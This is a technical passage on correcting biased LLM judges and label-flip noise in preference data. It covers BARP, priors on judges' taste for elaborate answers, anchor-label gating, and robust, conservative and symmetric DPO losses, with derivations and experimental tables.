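A whole line of solutions fits equally well, and BARP has no explicit prior to select among them. It starts with all scores and biases at zero and improves them in alternating steps until the fit stops getting better, so the starting values and step sizes determine which solution it reaches. Ferrara reports that different starting values lead to nearly the same result. If those values were random, this is weak evidence that the starting values don't matter, because the average starting bias across 50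 annotators would be about the same in every run.

An application to law students shows what is at stake. Ferrara treated three measures as annotators that compared 1,000 students: the LSAT admission test, undergraduate grades and first-year law school grades. BARP estimated that all three penalise non-white students. By the substitution above, other explanations fit the comparisons exactly as well:

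| Explanation | LSAT | Undergraduate grades | First-year grades | Change in non-white students' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARP's estimate | −1.53 | −0.73 | −1.79 | none |
| Undergraduate grades are fair | −0.80 | 0 | −1.06 | −0.73 |
| First-year grades are fair | +0.25 | +1.06 | 0 | −1.79 |

The comparisons show that undergraduate grades are more favourable to non-white students than the other two measures, by 0.80 and 1.06. They can't show whether the measures are unfair or whether unequal schooling has left real gaps in preparation. Ferrara suggests that BARP can also serve as a corrective in the second case, but whether to use it that way is a policy decision that can't be derived from the data.

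BARP was tested on photographs of people whose true ages were known. About 4,000 online workers had judged which of two people was older. Workers whom BARP estimated to see men as older made more errors in that direction on pairs of a man and a woman, while their estimated bias was unrelated to their errors on same-sex pairs. This confirms that BARP can rank workers by bias. The average estimated bias was close to zero, but the comparisons alone can't show that the crowd was fair on average, which could be checked against the true ages.

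### How a prior chooses the answer

The software still returns a single estimate of c because a penalty on large values selects one of the solutions that fit the data equally well. This penalty is equivalent to a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data about which values are plausible.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* works out which solution the prior picks. The prior there pulls all scores toward zero with strength λ and treats tastes of about size τ as normal. Write a_i for the apparent score of answer i. With N answers and plenty of data, the estimate is

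ĉ = λN · Cov(a, x) / (λN · Var(x) + 1/τ²).

The covariance Cov(a, x) is positive if elaborate answers tend to have higher apparent scores. When τ is large, ĉ reduces to the average apparent score of the elaborate answers minus that of the terse ones. The fit attributes the whole difference between the two groups to the judge's taste, which amounts to assuming that elaborate and terse answers are equally good on average.

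In the three-answer example, B's apparent score is 1.5 and the average for A and C is 0.5, so ĉ is 1. (With the paper's settings, λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1, it is 0.87.) B's corrected score is 0.5, and A becomes the best answer. This is right if the judge's taste is really 1. But if the judge is fair and B is the best answer, the same verdicts produce the same estimate, and the correction wrongly demotes B.

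A smaller τ shrinks ĉ toward zero. This strengthens the assumption that elaborate answers deserve their wins, so it isn't a more cautious choice. Estimating τ from the data doesn't help, because the data can't determine how much of those wins comes from answer quality and how much from the judges' bias.

### A test on 15 judges

The researchers tested the correction on answers whose quality they controlled. Each answer was an overview of the Moon containing six statements from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They added authoritative-sounding clauses with no content to about half of the answers. Each pool had 30 answers, exactly five of them fully correct. The judges compared every pair in both orders, giving 870 verdicts per pool.

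The table gives recall, the share of the five correct answers that appear in the top five of the fitted ranking. The plain model has no bias terms, and the corrected model has terms for elaboration and position.

| Judge | Pools | Estimated c | Recall, plain | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
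| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven stronger judges | 1–3 | 0.05 to 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five judges at the top. More comparisons would not have achieved this, because the plain model converges on the wrong five answers. The gains are statistically significant for Llama and Qwen. The other three judges had too few pools for any result to reach significance, although all of their gains were in the same direction. The correction also raised Llama's recall from 0.46 to 0.72 on ten further pools about Python and algorithms.

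The seven stronger judges, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, already found all five correct answers, so they could not improve. Claude Haiku 4.5, which seems to favor terse answers a little, got slightly worse.

Taking a majority vote over both display orders corrects for position but not for the preference for elaborate answers, and it left the average recall of the five biased judges at 0.61. The full model reached 0.85, as did a cruder method that fits the plain model first and then removes the part of the scores that correlates with elaboration. The matching results make sense because both methods assume that elaboration is unrelated to quality.

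That assumption held here by design, because the researchers discarded any assignment of the extra clauses whose correlation with quality was 0.12 or more. The experiment therefore shows that the correction works when its assumption holds, and that some cheap judges are biased enough for it to matter. It can't show how often the assumption holds elsewhere.

The feature the analyst corrects for also matters. GPT-4o mini preferred the elaborate version of an answer in every pair with equal content, but it penalised answers padded with obvious filler. A correction based on word count would treat both kinds of extra text alike.

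### When elaborate answers really are better

Suppose a judge's taste for elaborate answers is 1, and those answers are also better than the terse ones by 0.4 on average. The plain model overrates elaborate answers by 1. The corrected model attributes the whole gap of 1.4 to taste, so it underrates them by 0.4, which is a smaller error. If the elaborate answers are instead better by 1.5, the corrected model underrates them by 1.5, which is a larger error than the plain model's.

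LLMBar contains pairs of answers with human labels, and in its adversarial subsets the worse answer is superficially attractive. In the Neighbor subset, GPT-4o mini, used as the judge, chose the longer answer 40% of the time, though it was the better answer by the human labels only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the labels from 58% to 86% in Neighbor and from 63% to 80% in another adversarial subset. Agreement barely changed in the Natural subset (94% to 93%), where the longer answer won about equally often under the judge and the labels.

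However, the researchers fitted this correction to some of the human labels and tested it on the rest, so it relied on information that comparisons lack. LLMBar therefore shows that the judge's bias toward longer answers is an error on these pairs, but not that anyone could have removed it without the labels.

Without labels, the correction reduced recall on two other benchmarks. Longer summaries in SummEval tend to get higher human ratings, and correcting for length lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. In Nectar, which has seven ranked answers to each prompt, recall of the top two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence, because the reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which may itself reward detail.

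To find where the correction starts to hurt, the researchers varied the correlation between quality and elaboration in simulations. The benefit fell steadily as the correlation rose and disappeared at a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5 under the default settings. Changing the settings moved this crossing point between 0.22 and 0.60:

| What changed | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| Judge's taste of 0.5 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.22 / 0.50 / 0.55 / 0.60 |
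| Pool of 15 / 30 / 60 answers | 0.22 / 0.50 / 0.52 |

A strong bias does more damage, so removing it is worthwhile even if some real quality is lost with it. The strength of the priors hardly mattered. An analyst can't use any of these numbers as a threshold, though, because the comparisons don't reveal the correlation with true quality.

Some evidence suggests that the appearance and quality of answers are often correlated. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt had five LLM judges compare answers to questions with known solutions, then ranked the models that wrote them. The rankings agreed closely with rankings by accuracy (Kendall's τ above 0.79), and correcting for style and self-preference made little difference. In 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues. Yet rankings based on these pairs alone were still fairly accurate,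 with τ falling only from 0.8 to 0.68. Models that got more questions right apparently also wrote better-looking answers, so removing the influence of appearance would have removed useful information. The link may be weaker for tasks without checkable solutions, such as advice or creative writing.

### Showing the same content tersely and at length

In the first repair, the developer writes a terse and an elaborate version of some answers and gives both versions of each answer the same score in the model. When a judge compares the two versions, the scores cancel, so the log-odds of choosing the elaborate one are c plus or minus the position effect.

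Suppose the developer writes a terse version of answer B. If the judge prefers the elaborate version 73% of the time, after averaging the log-odds over both display orders, then c is 1 and B's true score is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the judge picks each version half the time, c is 0 and B really is the best answer. The earlier substitution no longer works because it would add δ to the true score of the elaborate version but not the terse one. Those two scores must be equal, so δ must be zero.

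If the elaborate version of B beats A more often than the terse version does, the difference also reveals c.

To measure how much information this adds, the researchers tried values of c from 1 below the best estimate to 1 above it. For each value, they found the scores that best fitted the verdicts. They then measured how much the fit varied over the range in nats, which express the natural logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. A difference of 10.8 nats means that the verdicts are about 49,000 times as probable under one value of c as under another.

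| Contents, each in two versions | Verdicts per pool | Separate scores for each version | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

With separate scores, the fit was equally good for every value of c in all 48 pools from four judges. Collecting 26 times as many verdicts made no difference, as follows from the proof. With shared scores, the same verdicts determine c more precisely as the number of contents grows. Too strong a prior can still distort the estimate, but an analyst can avoid this by weakening it.

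Both columns use the same verdicts, so the new information comes entirely from assuming that the two versions are equally good. That assumption was safe in the experiment because the added clauses had no content. In practice, headings or a fuller explanation may help the reader, and the estimate of c then includes that benefit.

An analyst could check whether a judge overvalues formatting by comparing its choices with people's on the same pairs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) did this for markdown formatting, using five judges and 30 pairs. Four of the judges chose the markdown answer more often than people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. GPT-4o chose it about as often as people did, so its preference may reflect better readability. Thirty pairs are too few to measure each judge's gap precisely.

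The design also requires control over how answers are written. A developer choosing between candidate answers can rewrite some of them, as long as the content stays the same, but someone analysing a log of old votes can't. Li and colleagues hope to run randomised trials of length and formatting on Chatbot Arena, which would supply this kind of evidence about human voters.

### Using anchor labels to decide whether to correct

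The other repair needs no rewriting. The developer collects a small set of anchor labels, which are trusted verdicts on some of the pairs, from people or from a stronger judge. The rule is to turn the correction on only if the corrected model agrees with the anchors at least as well as the plain one does. This rule, which the researchers call a gate, doesn't estimate c. It only checks whether the prior's assumption helps on the task at hand. (With enough trusted labels, an analyst can instead calibrate the judge's scores to them directly.)

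The test of the gate covered 60 pools and five judges, with 100 random sets of anchors drawn for each pool. The correction should have been on in the pools where elaboration was a spurious sign of quality and off in those where it was a legitimate one.

| Anchor labels | Correctly turned on | Recall in those pools | Wrongly turned on, out of 6,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 0.67 | 2 |
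| 10 | 34% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 20 | 49% | 0.73 | 0 |
| 40 | 59% | 0.76 | 0 |
| 60 | 51% | 0.74 | 0 |

(The recall figures cover all pools where elaboration was spurious, whether or not the gate turned the correction on.)

The gate almost never did harm. Even where it made no errors, the true error rate may not be zero, especially as the 6,000 decisions reuse the same 60 pools. If each pool counts as one observation, the upper limit of the 95% interval is 6.0% of pools with ten or more anchors and 11.5% with five. The gate is also too cautious. With 40 anchors, it failed to apply the correction in 41% of the pools that needed it, and recall was 0.76, compared with 0.85 when the correction was always on.

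At July 2026 prices, 40 anchors from a strong judge cost about $0.14, and GPT-4o mini's own comparisons on one pool cost $0.014. The total is about $0.154, compared with $0.28 for having GPT-5.1 make all the comparisons. If 100 pools share one decision, the total cost per pool falls to $0.0154. Reported recall is 0.89 for the corrected cheap judge and 0.93 for GPT-5.1. The 0.89 applies only when the gate turns the correction on, so the average would be lower.

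Sharing a decision across pools is safe only while the pools are similar. A developer who moves from factual overviews to tutorials, where readers may need a fuller explanation, has to collect new anchors. If those anchors come from a stronger judge that also rewards elaboration, they will tend to agree with the uncorrected ranking, and the gate will leave the bias in place.

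## Preference labels flipped at a constant rate

Misclicks and misreadings reverse recorded preferences regardless of what the answers contain, unlike a bias toward long answers or whichever answer comes first. The simplest model of these errors is symmetric noise, which reverses each recorded preference with the same probability ε, called the flip rate, where ε is below one half. Many corrections for symmetric noise come from research on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training chatbots.

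### Direct preference optimization

DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model by using the chatbot's own probabilities as scores. The latent score of an answer is

β · ln(probability under the chatbot in training / probability under the original chatbot),

where a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to the original. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the gap between them is 0.1 · ln 4, or about 0.14.

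DPO minimises the average of ℓ(z) = −ln σ(z) over all records, where z is the recorded winner's score minus the recorded loser's. This is maximum likelihood for the Bradley-Terry model, so flipped labels affect DPO, reward models and leaderboards in the same way.

### What flips do to the scores

Let p be the probability that an annotator truly prefers i to j. A record favours i if the annotator preferred i and no flip occurred, or preferred j and a flip did occur:

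p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is the same as p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flipping labels at a constant rate shrinks every win probability's distance from 50% by the same factor, and no probability crosses 50%. If answers A, B and C have scores 1, 0.5 and 0, and the flip rate ε is 0.2, A's recorded share of wins against B drops from 62% to 57%, as does B's against C, and A's share against C drops from 73% to 64%. The order of the answers stays the same, but with equally many votes on each pair, a fit that ignores the flips puts neighbouring answers 0.29 apart instead of 0.5.

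The records no longer fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. The log-odds are 0.296 for each of the two short gaps and 0.569 for the long one, which should equal their sum, 0.592. The misfit is small here but grows with the gaps, because a flip rate of 0.2 caps the recorded log-odds at ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however much better one answer is, so a true gap of 4 is recorded as 1.32.

The cap can reverse a ranking when score gaps are large and few of the possible pairs are compared. Suppose P, Q, R and S have true scores of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and annotators compare only P with S, Q with R, and R with S. The fit places P 1.32 above S. It places Q about 0.80 above R and R about 0.80 above S, which puts Q 1.61 above S. The fit therefore ranks Q above P, although P's true score is higher by 1.

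### Deriving the corrected loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look for a loss that can be computed from flipped records but equals the clean loss on average. Call it ℓ̃. If the clean record has gap z, the developer sees z with probability 1 − ε and −z with probability ε, so the requirement is

(1 − ε)ℓ̃(z) + εℓ̃(−z) = ℓ(z) for every z.

Since this holds for every z, it also holds with the sign reversed:

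(1 − ε)ℓ̃(−z) + εℓ̃(z) = ℓ(−z).

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The ℓ̃(−z) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, which leaves

ℓ̃(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

To check that this is unbiased, put it back into the first equation. The left side becomes

[(1 − ε)²ℓ(z) − ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) + ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − ε²ℓ(z)] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z).

The correction does not depend on the form of ℓ, so it works for reward models and for other losses. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* for a variant of DPO that scores an answer segment by segment.

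For the logistic loss, ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, and the correction simplifies to

ℓ̃(z) = ℓ(z) − εz / (1 − 2ε).

Robust DPO is therefore ordinary DPO plus a constant pull toward wider gaps, which offsets the shrinkage. If i wins a share q of the records against j, the loss for that pair is lowest at a win probability of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). This exactly reverses the effect of the flips, turning the recorded 57% back into 62%.

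The constant pull has a drawback when each pair has only one record, as in most chatbot training data. Then q is 0 or 1, and the formula gives a probability below 0 or above 1. Ordinary DPO also keeps widening the gap on such a pair, but its pull fades as the model fits the record. In robust DPO the pull never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), even when the record is wrong. The unbiasedness guarantee applies to a model chosen before seeing the records, so it doesn't stop a flexible model from memorising them.

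A third option is to use the exact likelihood of the flipped records, with loss −ln[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]. This is Crowd-BT with one shared reliability of η = 1 − ε. Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that the average of this loss differs from the clean loss, but with the right ε it is still an ordinary likelihood for a correct model, so the estimated scores converge on the truth under the usual conditions. The loss also levels off at −ln ε for records that the model strongly contradicts, so a few flips on easy pairs can't dominate the fit.

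### Conservative DPO flips the labels twice

Eric Mitchell had proposed a simpler remedy in 2023, conservative DPO, with the loss

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

It differs from the numerator of the robust loss by one sign. Chowdhury and colleagues derive it as an upper bound on the loss from the exact likelihood, using Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms). Minimising an upper bound need not minimise the thing it bounds, and here it doesn't. For a pair with recorded share q, the conservative loss is lowest at a win probability of (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q). That is the flip formula again, applied to records that already contain flips. With ε = 0.2 and plenty of votes on a single pair, the fitted gaps are:

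| True gap | Plain | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 4 |

Conservative DPO is better understood as a guard against overfitting. When a pair has only one label, it stops widening the gap at ln((1 − ε)/ε), while the other two losses keep widening it without limit.

### The cost of flips as ε nears one half

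Dividing by 1 − 2ε makes the corrected loss noisy. For a clean gap z, the loss takes one of two values that differ by z/(1 − 2ε), with probabilities 1 − ε and ε. Its variance is therefore

ε(1 − ε)z² / (1 − 2ε)².

The appendix of *Provably Robust DPO* gives the variance before division by 1 − 2ε as ε(1 − ε)z², which stays bounded. Leaving out the division doesn't change which model minimises the loss, but it doesn't help, because it also shrinks the average differences in loss between models by the factor 1 − 2ε.

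| ε | Variance of the corrected loss, as a multiple of z² | Comparisons needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.49 | 625 | 2,500 |

The last column is 1/(1 − 2ε)², which comes from the error bound. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the distance between the fitted and the best parameters is at most of order

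1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

for d parameters and n comparisons, leaving out factors that depend on β and on the range of the gaps. Halving the error takes four times the data, so offsetting a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) takes its square.

Label flips increase the number of votes needed to measure a quality gap, and no choice of loss can avoid this. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, each vote contains only (1 − 2ε)² as much information about the gap as it would without flips. Separating two answers with a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,600 votes without flips, about 4,400 at ε = 0.2 and about 40,000 at ε = 0.4. The increase is larger for lopsided pairs. At a gap of 4, the worse answer genuinely wins only 1.8% of votes, and a flip rate of 0.2 adds far more false wins than that, so measuring the gap equally well takes about 26 times as many votes.

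The bound assumes that ε is known and that the data cover every direction in which the parameters can vary. It shrinks to zero with more data only for models whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed features, as when a developer trains just the last layer of a network. For a full neural network, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large, which continued film reviews and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for positive sentiment. With 40% of 10,000 training preferences flipped, the average reward after 1,000 steps was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Plain DPO also reached 0.99 when trained on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the conservative loss did better than the plain one (0.87 against 0.78) but worse than the robust one (0.94). These flips were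 unusually easy to overcome because the researchers had discarded all pairs with nearly equal rewards.

### Guessing the flip rate

Robust DPO needs a value for ε. If the developer assumes e and the truth is ε, the fitted win probability for a pair with plenty of votes is

½ + (p − ½) · (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2e).

An assumed rate that is too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place. One that is too high exaggerates the gaps, and far enough above the truth it pushes probabilities past 1, so that no finite score fits. With a true rate of 0.2:

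| Assumed rate | Fitted gap, A over B (true 0.5) | Fitted gap, A over C (true 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.71 |
| 0.4 | 1.88 | infinite |

The better answer stays ahead in every row. A wrong guess mainly damages the distances.

Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) are consistent with this. The true scores were weighted sums of known features, and the table gives the error in the estimated weights relative to the size of the true weights. Each correction used the flip rate that performed best on a small set of clean labels.

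| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Conservative | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Robust | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The first column has no flips, but the corrections had to assume some, and robust DPO had nearly three times the error of the plain loss. At flip rates of 10% and above, robust DPO had much less error than the plain loss, and the exact likelihood had slightly less again. But almost all of the improvement is in the scale of the weights, and the corrections can't recover the information lost to the flips. The error in the weights' direction, which determines the ranking, averaged 0.383 radians for both plain and robust DPO when flips were present, compared with 0.150 for a fit to clean labels.

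In principle, the analyst can estimate ε from the records alone, because flips break additivity and the size of the break depends on ε. For A, B and C, however, the break is so small that detecting it at two standard errors takes about 98,000 votes on each pair. With neighbouring gaps of 2 instead of 0.5, about 150 votes per pair are enough. The analyst must also assume that the clean preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, since any other departure from it would look like flips.

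Asking an annotator the same question twice is a more direct check. If the annotator's preference stays fixed and each label is flipped independently with probability ε, the two labels agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), which is 68% at ε = 0.2. Annotators who are unsure also answer inconsistently, so this method tends to overstate ε.

Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε by accuracy on held-out preferences. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the true flip rate is unknown, 0.1 did best among the four values they tried. The held-out labels can contain flips too, but symmetric noise doesn't change which model is expected to be most accurate. For example, if labels are flipped at a rate of 0.2, a model that agrees with 80% of the clean labels is expected to agree with 68% of the noisy ones, while a model that agrees with 70% of the clean labels is expected to agree with 62%.

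### Losses that do not need the flip rate

Accuracy has this property because a record and its reversal always add up to one correct prediction. Any loss with ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K, for some constant K, shares it. Averaged over flips, such a loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

The flips multiply the loss by a positive number and add a constant, so the same model minimises it whatever ε is. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) base their method, SymPO, on this idea in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. One of their losses is σ(−z), the probability the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded preference.

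However, this loss can't recover how much better one answer is than another. If A truly beats B in 62% of verdicts, the average loss keeps falling as the fitted gap between their scores grows, so the best gap is infinite, just as it would be at 99%. Nishimori and colleagues argue that the order is enough to improve a chatbot. They prove that training on scores that rank all answers correctly raises its true average score above the original chatbot's. This is a modest guarantee, since the order alone doesn't show whether a slight improvement in one place is worth a large loss elsewhere.

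They tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit counts as better. With 20% of labels flipped, σ(−z) ordered 85.6% of test pairs correctly and the logistic loss 73.9%. At 40%, the figures were 68.8% and 58.3%. The theory doesn't explain this advantage, because with unlimited data a flexible model trained on the logistic loss would also learn the majority preference for every pair. A more likely reason is that the logistic loss keeps a large gradient on records that the model contradicts, so a network that trains on the same 10,000 pairs 100 times memorises the flipped labels. The gradient of σ(−z) shrinks on such records.

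In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 40% of labels flipped, SymPO won 60.7% of comparisons with reference answers from UltraFeedback, against 55.5% for plain DPO and 55.2% for robust DPO with the true flip rate. The robust DPO result may not reflect the method in the 2024 paper, because the formula in the appendix has a plus sign where that paper has a minus, which makes it the conservative DPO loss times a constant. The plus sign may be a misprint. The formula for conservative DPO beside it almost certainly contains one, since as written it would train the model to prefer the rejected answers.

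### Do asymmetric flips reduce to symmetric ones?

Nishimori and colleagues also claim that their method handles asymmetric flips. Let ε₁ be the probability of reversing a true preference for the answer listed first, and ε₂ the same for the answer listed second. Let π be the share of comparisons in which the annotator truly prefers the first. Their lemma says that these flips are equivalent to symmetric ones with the rate

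πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂.

Swapping the two answers in a pair and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged, so the analyst can imagine doing this to a random half of the pairs. Preferences for the first and second answers are then equally common and have the same average flip rate.

Writing out the two listing orders separately shows when this works. For a pair in which annotators truly prefer i with probability p, the chance that a record favours i is

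(1 − ε₁)p + ε₂(1 − p) if i comes first,

(1 − ε₂)p + ε₁(1 − p) if i comes second.

In each order, the expected loss is the chance that the label favors i times ℓ(z), plus the chance that it favors j times ℓ(−z), where z is i's score minus j's. If both orders are equally common for this pair, the chance that the label favors i averages to (1 − ε̄)p + ε̄(1 − p), with ε̄ = (ε₁ + ε₂)/2, which is the same as under symmetric flips at rate ε̄. This holds for any loss. If one order is more common for some pairs than for others, the averages don't reduce to a single flip rate.

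The formal statement in the appendix doesn't cover that case, because it proves only that the flip rates match after averaging over all pairs. The robustness result that builds on it requires the same rate within every pair. Relisting the data can't make the rates match within each pair, because the flips happened when the data was in its original order.

In one counterexample, the script always lists the older model first, and C is the oldest model and A the newest. Let ε₁ be 0 and ε₂ be 0.4, both within the range that the paper allows. A truly beats B 62% of the time, but A is listed second and loses 40% of those wins to flipped labels, which leaves it with 37%. Against C, B gets 37% and A gets 44%. All three majorities are wrong, so SymPO converges on the reverse of the true ranking, as any method that follows majorities would. The lemma's formula gives an average flip rate of only 26%,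 and the paper's result would guarantee the correct order at that rate.

The equivalence therefore requires the preferred answer to be equally likely to come first in every pair, unless ε₁ and ε₂ are equal. A developer can ensure this by randomising the order before annotators see the answers. In the example, randomising makes the flips symmetric with a rate of 0.2, and the recorded shares become the 57%, 57% and 64% from the start of this section.

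Randomising the order of the answers doesn't help with the paper's motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. The annotator favours GPT-4's answer in either position, so the flip rate depends on content. The paper's experiments with flipped labels all use symmetric flips, so they don't test the claim about asymmetric ones.

### Giving each comparison its own reliability

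A single flip rate treats all records alike, even obviously wrong ones. Luo and colleagues' reliability-weighted DPO uses the Crowd-BT formula but gives each record, rather than each annotator, its own reliability. This weight w runs from 1 (trusted) through ½ (ignored) to 0 (reversed). With one free weight per record, the model could fit any data, so a penalty keeps w at 1 unless the model's prediction disagrees strongly enough with the record. Training starts with plain DPO, then alternates between updating the reliability weights and updating the chatbot.

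This has limited power to detect flips. If the true gap is known and a record is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or clean, the best possible guess from that record alone is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|gap|). That is 1.8% at a gap of 4 but 38% at a gap of 0.5, where a flip is hard to tell from an ordinary upset.

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. Robust and conservative DPO received the true flip rate. The comparison also included PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, which estimates whether each label is clean, flipped or a tie. A reward model then judged each chatbot's answers to 2,000 prompts against those of a chatbot trained with plain DPO on the original labels. The table gives win rates after two passes through the data, averaged over three runs:

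| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovers most of the performance lost at 10% flips and about a third of it at 30%. Conservative DPO is worse than no correction, as expected from the double flip. The two methods that treat records individually seem unaffected by flips, but after a single pass, the win rate of reliability-weighted DPO still fell from 48.8% without flips to 31.6% at 30% flips.

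Finding flipped labels probably doesn't explain these win rates. Both methods beat plain DPO even when the researchers had flipped no labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped records no more often than random corrections would, yet it did as well as reliability-weighted DPO, whose corrections were better targeted. Even reliability-weighted DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped records, along with 11–13% of the clean ones. Its settings kept every weight above ½, so it never reversed a label.

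The method whose answers the reward model scored highest was among the worst at recovering the preferences in the data. With 30% of labels flipped, agreement with clean held-out preferences was 61.2% for reliability-weighted DPO, 64.3% for robust DPO, 65.3% for plain DPO and 66.9% for conservative DPO.

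## Preference labels whose errors depend on content

Noise is content-dependent, also called instance-dependent in papers, when the chance that a label is flipped varies with the prompt or the answers. A misclick can flip the label on any pair, but most other mistakes are more common on some pairs than on others. Annotators tire over long answers, guess when two answers are nearly equal, and overlook subtle flaws.

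Let p(x) be the probability that annotators truly prefer answer i to answer j in pair x, and let ε(x) be the flip rate for that pair. The share of records that favour i is then

p′(x) = (1 − ε(x)) · p(x) + ε(x) · (1 − p(x)).

This is the formula for a constant flip rate, except that each pair now has its own rate. Flips therefore multiply each pair's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε(x). The recorded majority is still right if ε(x) is below one half, but it is wrong on a misleading pair, where ε(x) is above one half. Collecting more votes on a misleading pair only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

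Errors that shrink some pairs' vote margins more than others can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A, B and C have latent scores 1, 0.5 and 0, and A is so long that annotators reverse 40% of their preferences in any comparison that includes it. They make no errors between B and C. A's recorded share falls to 52% against B and 55% against C, while B keeps its 62% against C. With equally many votes on each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first because B wins the most votes. Correcting every pair for the average flip rate of 27% still leaves B first, because it multiplies each pair's distance from 50% by the same factor.

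### One recorded share, many explanations

The analyst could undo the damage by giving each pair its own correction, but the votes on a single pair don't reveal ε(x). All of these combinations produce a recorded share of 60% for A over B:

| True share for A | Flip rate | True gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.375 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.75 | −0.85 |

A could be slightly better than B, much better, or worse. Even with unlimited votes, we would know that the recorded share is exactly 60% but could not tell which of these rows is correct.

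Some restrictions help:

- If every flip rate is below one half, the last row is impossible. The majority then shows which answer is better, and the recorded log-odds are a lower limit on the size of the gap.
- If a trusted source supplies p(x), the analyst can solve for the flip rate: ε(x) = (p − p′) / (2p − 1). This fails when p is exactly one half, because reversing a coin toss leaves another coin toss.
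- If many pairs share a flip rate, or a simple formula links the rate to features such as length, there may be fewer unknowns than recorded shares.

To apply the third restriction to the example with the long answer, suppose the analyst knows that B against C has no flips and that the two comparisons with A have the same flip rate. The three recorded shares then determine the three unknowns: the gap between A and B, the gap between B and C, and the flip rate, which is 40% here. But estimating the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 7,500 votes on each pair, compared with about 70 without flips.

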